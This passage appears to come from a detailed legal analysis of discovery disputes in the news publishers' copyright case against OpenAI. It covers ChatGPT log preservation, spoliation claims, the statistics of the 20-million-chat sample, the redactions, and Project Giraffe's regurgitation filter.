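OpenAI said the publishers had no evidence that anyone behaved this way. It cited *Griffith v. TikTok*, a 2024 ruling in which a court declined to penalise TikTok for keeping its two-week retention period, given the cost of changing it, the privacy concerns and TikTok's offer of sampled data. That case resembles OpenAI's situation before the order, but it is less useful for the period afterwards, when OpenAI was under an explicit instruction. The publishers relied on *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), in which a court found that keeping the data would not be unduly burdensome, and OpenAI answered that its own burden was much heavier.

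### The sworn estimates of cost

Monaco described that burden in a declaration he signed on 23 May 2025. He said OpenAI would have to expand the archive into searchable form and pay each month to store the larger copy. It would also have to build a tool to find strings of words similar to those in the publishers' articles. That would require full-time engineers and a large initial outlay, and each search would cost extra.

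Preserving every conversation on every product was a separate job. OpenAI said in its brief that this would require rebuilding parts of its core data systems and take at least months of engineering work. The public copies black out every dollar figure and nearly all the time estimates, so outsiders cannot check whether the figures and estimates were reasonable.

Several of these costs had little to do with preservation. OpenAI could have stopped deleting chats without decompressing or searching its archive. It needed to search only if it wanted to keep the relevant chats and delete the rest. The publishers say they had proposed searching each month's logs for their content before OpenAI deleted or compressed them. This would have avoided the cost of decompression, but OpenAI would still have needed a tool that could handle the publishers' millions of articles.

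A working filter would also have been better for users, because it could have limited preservation to a very small share of conversations and let everyone else keep deleting theirs. By saying that it could not pick out the relevant chats, OpenAI made a broad order more likely. The company was unlucky if that statement was true, but if it was false, as the publishers allege, OpenAI caused much of the intrusion on its users.

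OpenAI's brief acknowledged that the most recent 30 days of chats were searchable. The company had already searched them for accounts connected with the lawsuit, using what it called simple text queries of a few sentences. It said it would not be practical to search for all the publishers' works this way, even in a single month of chats. The publishers say OpenAI also searched its API logs, soon after the Times sued, for the examples of copied articles attached to the complaint.

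The memorandum claims that none of Monaco's five declarations mentioned OpenAI's ability to search logs. That seems too broad, because OpenAI's brief cites his May declaration for the point that the last 30 days were searchable and the archive was not. The publishers have a stronger argument if, as they allege, Project Giraffe had already given OpenAI tools for searching tens of millions of older conversations. Such tools could have made Monaco's estimates misleading, while the ability to run a few text queries on recent chats would not have.

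### How the judges ruled and how the order ended

On 16 May, Wang refused to reconsider or narrow her order. She found that OpenAI had offered no facts or law that justified a different result, but she allowed it to ask again and left open the question of proportionality. She asked both sides for ways to limit future preservation, or to test whether the deleted logs differed from the retained ones.

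In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI offered to preserve future conversations from accounts that the publishers identified as having produced relevant output. It also offered to draw two anonymous random samples, one from the chats it normally kept and one from those chats plus those it would normally have deleted. In return, it wanted the publishers to agree to end the order, but they refused.

The proposed comparison would have understated any difference between retained and deleted chats because it mixed the deleted chats into a much larger pool. In the invented example above, the two samples would show rates of 1 and 1.4 in 10,000, while a direct comparison of retained and deleted chats would show 1 and 5 in 10,000. A test in mid-2025 would also have revealed little about the chats that users deleted in early 2024, when the lawsuit was recent news.

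At the conference of 27 May, Wang endorsed the idea of a comparison and told the parties to pursue it, but kept the order in force. According to OpenAI, she confirmed that the order covered only consumer ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI thought including the API made no sense, because API customers cannot selectively delete logs to hide what they have done. It added that the publishers had never explained why a software developer would use the API to read their articles. But developers build products for other people, who could receive copied text.

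OpenAI later ran the comparison on an extended version of its 30-day tables. The memorandum reports the result, but it is redacted in the public version. That result is probably the most informative evidence on whether the deletions distorted the record.

OpenAI objected on 3 June and asked Stein to cancel the order. A district judge sets aside a magistrate judge's order of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. OpenAI argued that the order served no useful purpose, imposed a disproportionate burden and rested on the publishers' false account of its deletions. It also complained that Wang had ruled before it could respond to their latest letter.

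Stein rejected the objection that month, and OpenAI had to keep preserving the logs, Law360 reported. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that he suggested OpenAI's own user agreement allowed it to retain data for a legal process. That is a fair answer to the claim that the order broke the contract with users, but a less satisfactory one for users who pressed "delete" and reasonably expected the chat to disappear. OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May but did not tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

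The continuing duty ended with the agreed order of 9 October 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, and Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, noted a further exception for flagged accounts. This exception is close to the account-by-account preservation that OpenAI had proposed in May. OpenAI now says on its website that it "fought" the demand and "restored our users' control over their private chats". It got the result it wanted, but through an agreement, after both judges had ruled against it.

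### Whether OpenAI obeyed

The publishers allege that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and "took no steps". They base this on Monaco's testimony of April 2026, most of which is redacted. Their account is difficult to reconcile with the papers from 2025. On 16 May Wang wrote that she appreciated that OpenAI had "already begun to take necessary steps to comply". A week later OpenAI told her it was holding certain ChatGPT conversations in a separate database. By June it said it was preserving the text of prompts and outputs for both consumer ChatGPT and the API.

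The publishers' best evidence that OpenAI did not comply fully is that some conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million disappeared after the order. The order's wording covered old chats as well as new ones, so it applied to a chat from 2023 that a user deleted in July 2025. If OpenAI saved only new conversations and kept purging old ones, it did not comply with the order. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang described an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied, and called her order explicit. Her remarks showed concern but were not a finding that OpenAI had violated the order.

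### The spoliation request of January 2026

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The publishers formally raised it in a letter to Wang in early January 2026. *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026) reported on the dispute on 9 January. The publishers wanted Wang to hold OpenAI in contempt and sanction it, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. Their letter says that since the Times sued, OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of consumer logs on 24 occasions, which made them "functionally unavailable". It also says OpenAI had destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save.

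A routine monthly process would produce about 24 rounds of compression between the Times's complaint and 9 January 2026, a span of 744 days, or nearly 25 periods of 30 days. This makes a deliberate campaign of compression less likely. It does not fully excuse OpenAI, because a company in litigation is supposed to review its routine processes, and each round moved another month of searchable chats into an archive that OpenAI would later describe as too expensive to search.

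The billions of purged consumer chats are the more serious part of the request because nobody can recover them. The enterprise logs are the least serious part, since OpenAI told the publishers that it does not possess or control them, and the letter contains no accusation that OpenAI destroyed them.

When the publishers first mentioned spoliation sanctions, in May 2025, OpenAI called the idea "frivolous". It argued that it had no duty to keep the deleted chats, had taken reasonable steps, had caused the publishers no harm and had openly told them what it was doing. It also treated proof that it intended to deprive the publishers of evidence as a requirement for any sanction, although the federal rule on lost electronic evidence requires such proof only for the harshest ones.

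The point about openness is persuasive, since a company that plans to destroy evidence secretly does not usually describe its deletion policy to the other side. It is much less persuasive for any chats OpenAI deleted after 13 May 2025. Wang put off deciding the request in March 2026, and the publishers included its main allegations in their July motion.

### OpenAI's accusation against the Times

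OpenAI made a similar complaint about the Times in late July 2025, accusing the paper of destroying evidence that its employees used AI tools at work (Miller, 2025, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of destroying employee questions to AI tools*). It asked for more time to question witnesses about the alleged destruction and about any surviving logs of employees' prompts. OpenAI claims on its website that the Times "secretly deleted evidence" of its extensive internal use of OpenAI's models, and that this was "undisputed in court".

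On 22 September 2025, Wang denied a request by OpenAI and Microsoft for the user logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool that the Times uses internally, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025). She found the logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case, and said the companies had misunderstood which "use" matters for fair use.

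Her ruling weakens OpenAI's accusation, because the duty to preserve covers only relevant evidence. The accusation may still have some force, since the prompts OpenAI says the Times deleted may not all have come from ChatExplorer. OpenAI also might not have had its own copies of some of them, because it agreed not to retain certain of the paper's conversations when the Times became a customer in June 2023. If the Times did delete records it should have kept, that would be a reason to penalise the Times, but it would not excuse OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT logs.

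## The sample of 20 million conversations

OpenAI told the publishers that it could not search its compressed archive in full. In an objection filed with Judge Stein on 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that finding every chat in which a user mentioned "The New York Times" would require decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed that OpenAI would decompress a small sample of the archive, experts would count the chats with copied text, and the rate in the sample would serve as an estimate for the whole archive.

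In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions*, the publishers argue that they accepted a sample only because OpenAI had misdescribed what it could search. They quote an OpenAI lawyer who told the court on 26 June 2025 that the chats were "not something that can be searched".

Sampling is a good way to estimate a rate, even when a full search is possible, but a poor way to find particular articles. OpenAI said it held more than 60 billion records, so a sample of 20 million chats is roughly one in 3,000. If ChatGPT had copied the earlier example's ferry story in 100 conversations, there would be about a 3% chance that the sample included any of them.

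### From 1.4 billion to 20 million

OpenAI says the publishers proposed a method on 20 May 2025 that would have required more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and in July the publishers asked Wang to order 120 million. The memorandum calls the 120 million their original request and doesn't mention the 1.4 billion.

The publishers wanted a large sample because copied articles are rare. In July they and their expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would contain relevant output. Statisticians often choose a sample size with Cochran's formula, and Wang noted that OpenAI had relied on another court's use of it:

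n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here n is the number of conversations to draw, p is the expected rate, e is the acceptable margin of error, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. When p is tiny, e must be even smaller, and because the formula squares e, n becomes very large. Measuring a rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38 million conversations if the rate is 0.001%, and about 6.4 million if it is 0.006%.

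The next table applies the publishers' two estimates to the three sizes under discussion.

| Sample size | Relevant chats expected at 0.001% | Relevant chats expected at 0.006% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200, give or take 14% | 1,200, give or take 6% |
| 120 million | 1,200, give or take 6% | 7,200, give or take 2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000, give or take 2% | 84,000, give or take 1% |

OpenAI's sample of 20 million conversations was large enough to estimate a single overall rate but small for more detailed breakdowns. Two hundred relevant chats spread over two years come to about eight a month, and a monthly rate based on eight chats has a margin of error of around 70%. An expert comparing newspapers or versions of ChatGPT would have the same problem.

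OpenAI objected to the larger sample mainly on cost. Its lawyers wrote on 18 July that the computing and engineering work grew in proportion to the number of records. In his declaration of 4 August, Vincent Monaco gave separate estimates, redacted in the public copy, for 20 million and 120 million conversations. He also doubted that OpenAI could extract 120 million at once. The publishers reply that OpenAI had already removed personal details from 78 million chats for Project Giraffe. That is nearly four times as many as OpenAI was offering, but fewer than the 120 million the publishers wanted.

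The publishers accepted 20 million conversations that summer as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. The sample was around 0.03% of OpenAI's logs, which numbered in the tens of billions. Andrew Lee of the law firm Jones Walker put it at 0.5% in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), but that would be correct only if OpenAI had four billion logs.

### Which conversations went in

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024, the same period from which the publishers had requested 120 million conversations. It contains only consumer chats. It excludes chats from ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI described the chats as randomly sampled, according to the same article.

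The publishers chose the sample themselves from a list OpenAI had given them, which contained basic facts about each conversation but no text. In August 2025 they sent back nearly 20 million entries. In the memorandum, their lawyers describe the sample as "carefully selected to represent, as much as possible," all ChatGPT output, but a few pages later they write that the publishers had kept the right to seek a "true representative sample". These descriptions are not fully consistent, and the publishers' case for distortion is stronger if the first is accurate.

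Even a perfect sample from that list could represent only the chats OpenAI still had. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reported that the publishers alleged in a late 2025 filing that OpenAI had destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the Times sued. If so, the sample for that month represents only the remaining two thirds.

OpenAI then began to retrieve the chosen chats, decompress them and remove identifying details. Monaco had estimated that removing the details would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. OpenAI handed over the sample in mid-December, about four months after it received the list.

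### All of the chats, or only the matching ones

On 14 October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the whole sample. OpenAI refused but offered to help find the relevant chats within it. The next day the publishers asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce the sample, arguing that it had "reneged" on an agreement. OpenAI called this false and said the two sides had agreed on what to retrieve but had never discussed how much of it the publishers would receive.

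OpenAI proposed its alternative in writing on 30 October. The parties would run search terms and n-gram matching over the 20 million chats, and OpenAI would produce the ones that matched the publishers' work. For the rest, the publishers would get the output of classifiers, programs that sort chats by topic or purpose, so they could study how people use ChatGPT without reading the chats.

Wang rejected this approach in a two-page order dated 7 November, which the parties received on 10 November. She did not decide who was right about the agreement. Production was appropriate either way, she wrote, because OpenAI had failed to explain why its users needed more protection than they already had from the removal of identifying details and from the protective order, which restricts who may see confidential evidence. She gave OpenAI until 14 November, or until seven days after it finished removing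 the identifying details, to produce the conversations.

She also relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers obtained a whole sample of five million records from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that Anthropic had volunteered its sample and that the judge in that case had never ruled on whether to filter it. In their letter of 12 November, News Plaintiffs (2025) answered with a transcript from May in which OpenAI's lawyer had called *Concord* the "most pertinent and relevant" case. The transcript was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the lawyer had been discussing how large a sample should be. OpenAI had the better reading of *Concord* on whether to hand over the whole sample.

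### Were 99.99% of the chats irrelevant?

OpenAI's main objection was that the order exposed nearly 20 million private chats to reach between 200 and 1,200 useful ones. It based those figures on the publishers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output.

The News Plaintiffs denied making that concession. They said OpenAI's research showed that 14% to 24% of users seek information about people, current events, products and recipes, the kind of material they publish. OpenAI (2025) replied on 14 November that a chat about how to poach an egg had nothing to do with their claims. This was not the best example, because the Times runs a large recipe business, but OpenAI was right that a category called "Seeking Information" is far too broad to measure overlap with the publishers' work.

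The two sides used "relevant" in different senses. The July estimate concerned chats that contain the publishers' content. Chats without that content can still help show what people use ChatGPT for, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in an updated objection of 10 December that its defences rely in part on ChatGPT being used mostly for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI could not easily rely on the ordinary chats while withholding them, although it did offer the classifier results as a substitute.

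The total is known to be about 20 million, so the publishers could calculate a rate without the whole sample if a filter found every copied article. But they could not have tested the filter without access to most of the chats it rejected. Suppose the sample holds 1,000 chats with copied or closely paraphrased articles and the filter finds 700. The other 300 would be scattered among nearly 20 million rejected chats, and a random check of 100,000 of those would be expected to turn up one or two.

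The publishers did not make this argument prominently. According to OpenAI, their only stated objection was that sharing search terms might reveal their lawyers' thinking. OpenAI replied that both sides had traded search terms throughout the case.

OpenAI also had a good technical point. The publishers had formally requested only chats "related to" their content, so the order gave them more than they had asked for. The order of 7 November also did not discuss proportionality, the rule that discovery should be worth its cost and intrusion.

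Wang addressed proportionality on 3 December, when she refused to reconsider. She found that all 20 million chats were relevant to the publishers' claims or OpenAI's defences, and that users' privacy concerns were "sincere" but producing the chats would impose a minimal burden. In a footnote she asked why OpenAI had removed identifying details from the entire sample if it had never meant to produce it all. Either it had changed its mind or it had done the work as a tactic or for some unknown reason, she wrote, and "neither bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI reasonably answers that it always removes identifying details before it searches the content of chats, and that it had done so with a million messages for a research paper whose authors were not allowed to read them.

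The next day Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors suing in the parallel cases.

### The privacy appeal

OpenAI's objection to Stein focused on the sensitive information that de-identification leaves in the conversations. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it is not designed to remove a user's medical history, finances, trading strategy or confidential source code. Such details can also identify a person. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

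OpenAI also accused Wang of a double standard because she had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' 82,150 AI logs. The Times had resisted by citing the same kind of private detail. The comparison is more awkward for the Times than for Wang, who had found the employees' logs irrelevant and the 20 million conversations relevant.

OpenAI's main precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court above Stein. The trial judge in that case had ordered disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations involving hundreds of innocent people. The appeals court held that the judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant conversations, and that a protective order did not justify disclosing the rest.

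Stein affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He found that ChatGPT users have a weaker privacy interest than people recorded on a wiretap, because they "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. Lee reported that Stein cited three protections for users: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI had complained that Wang never explained why she rejected the filter. According to Belanger, Stein found no error because Wang had "adequately explained her reasons" for ordering the entire sample. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

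The distinction from wiretaps is sound in that nobody secretly recorded ChatGPT's users. But a person who tells a chatbot about an illness has chosen to share it with OpenAI, not with a newspaper's lawyers, and the first of Stein's protections does not protect anyone whose chat is among the 20 million. Stein also reviewed Wang's rulings under a deferential standard. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his holding that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", which leaves open whether he would have ordered the same thing himself.

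The decision changed little in practice because OpenAI had already produced the sample on 15 December, five days after Wang refused to suspend her order during the appeal. OpenAI says it provides the data under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that are not directly relevant.

### Nineteen billion redactions

The 15 December 2025 version was nearly useless to the publishers. OpenAI had used an AI tool to mask personal information, and the tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. At a hearing on 15 January 2026, Wang used a figure of 15.4 million logs, which gives an average of about 1,230, and asked OpenAI to explain "over a thousand redactions per unit". The memorandum quotes her figure but contains no explanation of why it is lower than 20 million.

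Both averages are very high. In a 3,000-word conversation, 950 single-word redactions would remove nearly a third of the text. Many chats are shorter, so the tool may also have masked fields outside the text or counted parts of words separately.

Redaction on this scale defeats the searches the publishers needed to run. The sentence from the earlier example, "The ferry company hid engine faults from its inspectors for three years", contains nine runs of four words (4-grams). Masking only "hid" and "its" breaks eight of them. A program looking for matching 4-grams would find only "inspectors for three years" and would probably discard it as a chance match.

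OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust" and told Wang that it had "augmented" an existing tool. She replied that the company had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs. She told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026).

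The publishers write that the court "found" the production unusable. Wang said so from the bench while questioning OpenAI's lawyers. Her remark carries weight, but it is not the same as a finding in a written order. OpenAI had given her some warning in its letter of 14 November. It said that its original process assumed a filtered set, that producing everything would create new privacy risks, and that it would need about two more weeks to strengthen the process. But the letter did not suggest that the result would be unsearchable. OpenAI had the technical skill to test a few thousand redacted chats before it delivered millions, and a quick test would have exposed the problem.

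OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week after the hearing. This shows that OpenAI obeyed promptly once Wang complained, but also that it could have produced a usable version earlier.

The publishers say that many redactions remain, some of them over their own names and web domains. Those redactions make paraphrased articles especially hard to find. If ChatGPT fetched the ferry story and paraphrased it, the newspaper's web address may be the clearest sign of where the answer came from. With the address masked, an expert has to recognise the story from its wording, and a paraphrase keeps little of the original wording.

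### The conversations OpenAI replaced

Some of the chats the publishers selected no longer existed when OpenAI produced the sample. The publishers say OpenAI replaced them with more than a million others, or 5% of the sample, and blame deletions that continued despite the preservation order. They chose from a list that was already months old, so some of the chats may have disappeared before they were selected. That would not excuse any deletion the order forbade, but it would mean OpenAI did not always know, when chats were deleted, that the publishers wanted them.

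OpenAI replaced another 731,402 conversations because of what it called a "processing error". Its lawyers disclosed that number in an email on 22 January 2026, the day of the revised production. Monaco explained the error at his deposition six days later, but the public copy of the memorandum redacts his explanation and the conclusion the publishers' expert drew from it.

The publishers claim that the two groups make up 10% of the sample. In one passage they write that OpenAI deleted 5% of the chosen logs and substituted "another 5%", and so inserted "over two million logs of its own choosing". Their own figures do not support this:

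- 731,402 is 3.7% of 20 million, not 5%.
- Added to one million deleted chats, it makes 1,731,402, or 8.7%.
- That is 268,598 short of two million.

"Over a million" deletions could mean somewhat more than a million, but the total would reach two million only if there were nearly 1.27 million deletions. That is 6.3% of the sample, too much to round to 5%. The public copy redacts a figure for the deleted logs in another passage, so readers can't confirm the exact number. Based on the visible numbers, OpenAI replaced about 1.7 million conversations, a little under 9% of the sample. Rounding that up to 10% is a small exaggeration, but calling it "over two million" is harder to defend in a motion that accuses the other side of misstatements.

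### When replacing a tenth of a sample matters

Suppose for simplicity that OpenAI did lose and replace exactly a tenth of a random sample, or two million chats, and that 1 in 10,000 of the other 18 million contains a copied article. Suppose also that OpenAI picked the replacements at random from similar surviving chats, so copied articles are equally common in them. An expert who examines the finished sample will find about 2,000 copied articles and report a rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate is correct for the original sample only if the two million lost chats had the same rate, and nobody can examine them to check.

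| Rate among the lost chats | Copied articles lost | True rate in the original sample | Rate the expert reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 20 in 10,000 | 4,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| None | 0 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 |

If the lost chats resemble the rest, replacing them does not bias the estimate. If they contain 20 times as much copied text as the rest, the expert's estimate is about a third of the true rate. If they contain none, the estimate is 11% too high. This is the largest possible error in the publishers' favour, but an error in OpenAI's favour can be many times larger.

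The replacements, which the publishers describe as "of its own choosing", matter much less than the losses. If OpenAI had left the two million places empty, the expert would have reached the same estimate from 18 million chats. Even if OpenAI had hand-picked replacements with no copied text, the expert would have found 1,800 copied articles in 20 million chats, or 0.9 in 10,000, which is only a tenth below the rate among the chats that survived.

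For the losses to hide half of the copying, the missing tenth of the chats would need to contain copying at about 11 times the rate of the rest. This is conceivable for chats that users deleted, since someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might want to remove the evidence, as Wang had once imagined. But people also delete chats about their health or their employers, and a large number of those would dilute the effect. No user chose to remove the chats lost to the processing error. That error would leave the rates unchanged if it was random, but could change them a good deal if it mainly affected a particular kind of chat.

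### Conversations that used grounding

The publishers allege that the replacements left the sample with too few chats that used grounding, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages to answer a question. The figures supporting this claim are redacted.

Suppose a tenth of the original sample, or two million chats, used grounding, and the processing error removed 730,000 chats, all of them grounded. Random replacements would include about 73,000 grounded chats, so the grounded share of the sample would fall from 10% to 6.7%. If 40 in 10,000 grounded chats contained copied text, against 1 in 10,000 of the others, the overall rate would fall from 4.9 to 3.6 in 10,000, an underestimate of about a quarter. If the error had removed chats at random, it would have removed about 73,000 grounded chats, and the replacements would have restored about the same number.

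Statisticians can often correct this kind of distortion. An expert who knew that grounded chats should be 10% of the total could count each remaining one about one and a half times, which would bring the estimate back to 4.9. This works only if the lost grounded chats resembled the remaining ones. It also requires a reliable figure for the true share of grounded chats. That figure would have to come from OpenAI's records, and the publishers no longer trust what OpenAI tells them about its records.

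The sample's period also contributed to the shortage of grounded chats. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's built-in web search on 31 October 2024, at first mainly for paying subscribers, after offering them a more limited browsing feature in 2023. The sample ends in November 2024, so it covers only about a month of built-in search. The publishers had asked for that period, and grounded chats would have been scarce even if OpenAI had delivered every conversation on their list.

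However, the loss of each grounded conversation matters more because few collections contain any. According to the memorandum, the two large collections of chats from Project Giraffe have none. The only collections that do are the 20 million sample and a further set that OpenAI produced on 28 May 2026. The publishers call the sample's grounded chats their principal evidence of infringement through web retrieval.

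## Project Giraffe and the testimony of April 2026

The two large collections of chats without grounding came from Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on measuring and blocking regurgitation. The project is also the publishers' main evidence that OpenAI could search its data all along, because measuring how often a chatbot copies articles requires looking for the copies. They rely on Vincent Monaco's testimony about the project, which he gave for OpenAI on 8 April 2026. Nearly all of his words are blacked out in the public copy of the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions*, so outsiders mostly have the publishers' paraphrase.

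By that account, OpenAI began the work in May 2022, about six months before it launched ChatGPT. The stated reason is blacked out. In January 2024, OpenAI publicly called regurgitation a bug that it was "working to drive to zero", as Fortune (2024) reported. The publishers first saw the project's name in June 2024, on a list of search terms OpenAI had emailed them.

### How a filter can block copied text

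OpenAI's solution was a filter that could block regurgitated text. The word before "filter" is blacked out in the public copy of the memorandum. Сизов (2026) calls it a "Bloom" filter in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian retelling of a TechCrunch story. A Bloom filter is a standard method for checking whether an item belongs to a very large set.

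An output filter of this general kind needs a reference collection of texts that the model should not repeat. Engineers store the n-grams (runs of words) from these texts, and a program checks each run in the model's answer against the stored ones. If many match in a row, the program can stop the answer and record a hit.

If the four copied paragraphs of the ferry story have 200 words, they contain 193 runs of eight words. The two words ChatGPT changed break at most 16 of them, so the filter would still find at least 177 matches.

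A Bloom filter saves space by not storing the runs themselves. It starts as a long row of bits, all set to zero. For each run in the reference collection, several mathematical functions convert the words into positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to one. To check a run from an answer, the program calculates its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is still zero, the run is definitely not in the collection. If all of them are one, it probably is. The chance of a false match is approximately

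(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of stored runs, m the number of bits and k the number of functions. With ten bits per run and seven functions, the chance is about 0.8%. Requiring five matches in a row cuts it to roughly one in 30 billion, if the errors are independent. At 1,000 words each, the nearly 20 million works in the publishers' claims would yield about 20 billion runs, and a Bloom filter for all of them would take up 25 gigabytes.

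A basic Bloom filter can't identify the article or publisher a matching run came from. It also detects only text that engineers have put into it. In January 2026, Monaco could describe the contents of OpenAI's filter only as "the first few sentences of" something blacked out in the court's order. A filter that held only the openings of articles would catch the ferry answer but miss an answer that began copying halfway through the story.

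The same kind of program can check stored conversations as well as new answers. If 78 million conversations averaged 800 words, checking them would take about 62 billion lookups. One processor making a million lookups per second would finish in about 17 hours. Matching therefore takes little computing time once the text is decompressed and in one place. Most of the cost of searching OpenAI's archive would come from retrieving the chats and paying engineers to build and test the system.

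### The three kinds of tools

The publishers write that Project Giraffe required OpenAI to build tools for searching training data, removing personal details from chats, and testing chats.

The search tools looked for the publishers' content in the training datasets. OpenAI then "pruned" the results, keeping only Times text with a high enough "likelihood of regurgitation". This would leave a list of the Times material that OpenAI's models were most likely to repeat. A filter could use such a list as a compact reference collection, though the visible text doesn't establish that OpenAI used it that way. The pruning would also mean that OpenAI had estimated how likely its models were to repeat particular Times content, which is close to what the publishers had been asking since February 2024.

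The publishers often accuse OpenAI of hiding its searches for two years, but their own account of their legal costs gives a shorter period for the training data. In it, they write that OpenAI produced its "training dataset searches" nine months after the September 2024 hearing, which means June 2025.

OpenAI used the second set of tools to remove names and other identifying details from ChatGPT conversations. It used the third to run tests that it called "evaluations". Most of what these tests measured is redacted in the public copy, but the publishers say in an unredacted passage that OpenAI developed search tools for the tests and used them on large sets of ChatGPT conversations. According to the visible text, some of this work took place in May and June 2023, shortly after the Times wrote to OpenAI about unauthorised use of the newspaper's articles, and some in 2024. The results are also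 redacted, so outsiders can't use them to check OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare.

Monaco listed "the various folks from our legal team" among the people who worked on the project, and the publishers allege that at least one of OpenAI's outside lawyers knew about the searches. They also cite a document that OpenAI's list of privileged documents describes as "prepared at the direction of" its current outside counsel. US law often protects work that lawyers commission for a lawsuit, so OpenAI may have had a valid reason to withhold some of the evaluations. The publishers asked the court to make OpenAI produce any evaluations made after the suits began, or at least list them as privileged. The court refused but left the publishers free to ask again.

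A report can be privileged even if the existence of a search tool is not, and privilege would not excuse telling a judge that no such tool existed.

### The collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations

By June 2023, OpenAI had assembled the larger Giraffe collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations, according to the memorandum. The visible text gives no date for the smaller collection of 10 million. Bloomberg Law reported that all 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI introduced its filter. If Сизов is right that the filter came into use shortly after the Times sued, the conversations date from about the start of 2024 at the latest.

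The collections are valuable to the publishers partly because they are older. A working filter stops some copied text from reaching users, so later logs should contain less of it, and the older chats are better evidence of what the models did without the filter. The collections are also much larger than the sample of 20 million chats. At the rates the publishers estimated in July 2025, 88 million chats would include 880 to 5,280 with relevant output, more than four times as many as the sample would.

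The collections can supplement the sample but can't replace it, because they lack grounded chats and cover too short a period to show how people used ChatGPT over the sample's two years.

### What a corporate representative must know

The publishers learned most of this by questioning Monaco, whom Сизов describes as a data-protection engineer. He testified on 27 January 2026 as OpenAI's corporate representative under Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and on 28 January as an individual.

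An ordinary witness who doesn't know an answer can simply say so, but a corporate representative has to give the company's knowledge, which may be spread across many employees and documents. In *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition*, Wang (2026) explained that a company must prepare its representative using whatever information is reasonably available from documents, past employees and other sources. The representative doesn't need to have personal knowledge of the subject or remember every detail, but the company must make a conscientious, good-faith effort to prepare them to answer fully and without evasion.

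The representative's answers bind the company. If a properly prepared representative says they don't know something, a court can later hold the company to that answer. Without the duty to prepare, a company could choose an employee who knew very little and keep the rest of its knowledge out of the deposition.

Wang cited a ruling that inadequacies in testimony must be "egregious" to warrant sanctions, and that a lack of detail on a few points is not enough.

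### The deposition of January 2026

OpenAI chose Monaco to testify on three topics concerning regurgitation and Project Giraffe. It had told the court that he knew more about the project than any of its other engineers, according to *Judge slams key OpenAI witness in copyright infringement case for ‘hazy recollections’* (2026) in the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. Monaco had written some of the project's code, so he was a reasonable choice, but he still had to learn what his colleagues knew.

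He estimated that he had spent two to five hours preparing for all three topics. He had looked at source code, meeting notes, part of a colleague's deposition, a document by another colleague, Lilian Weng, and some figures on how often the filter had found a match. He had spoken only to lawyers. At the start of the session he had to ask whether this was the day he was representing the company.

Monaco named three colleagues who had worked on Giraffe. He said there were others but that he would have to check the meeting notes to name them, although he had reviewed those notes to prepare. When a lawyer asked whether the four of them had done most of the work, he paused for 18 seconds and said he couldn't be sure. In another exchange, he did not know how many times OpenAI had done something that is redacted in the order, whether it was more than ten, or who would know.

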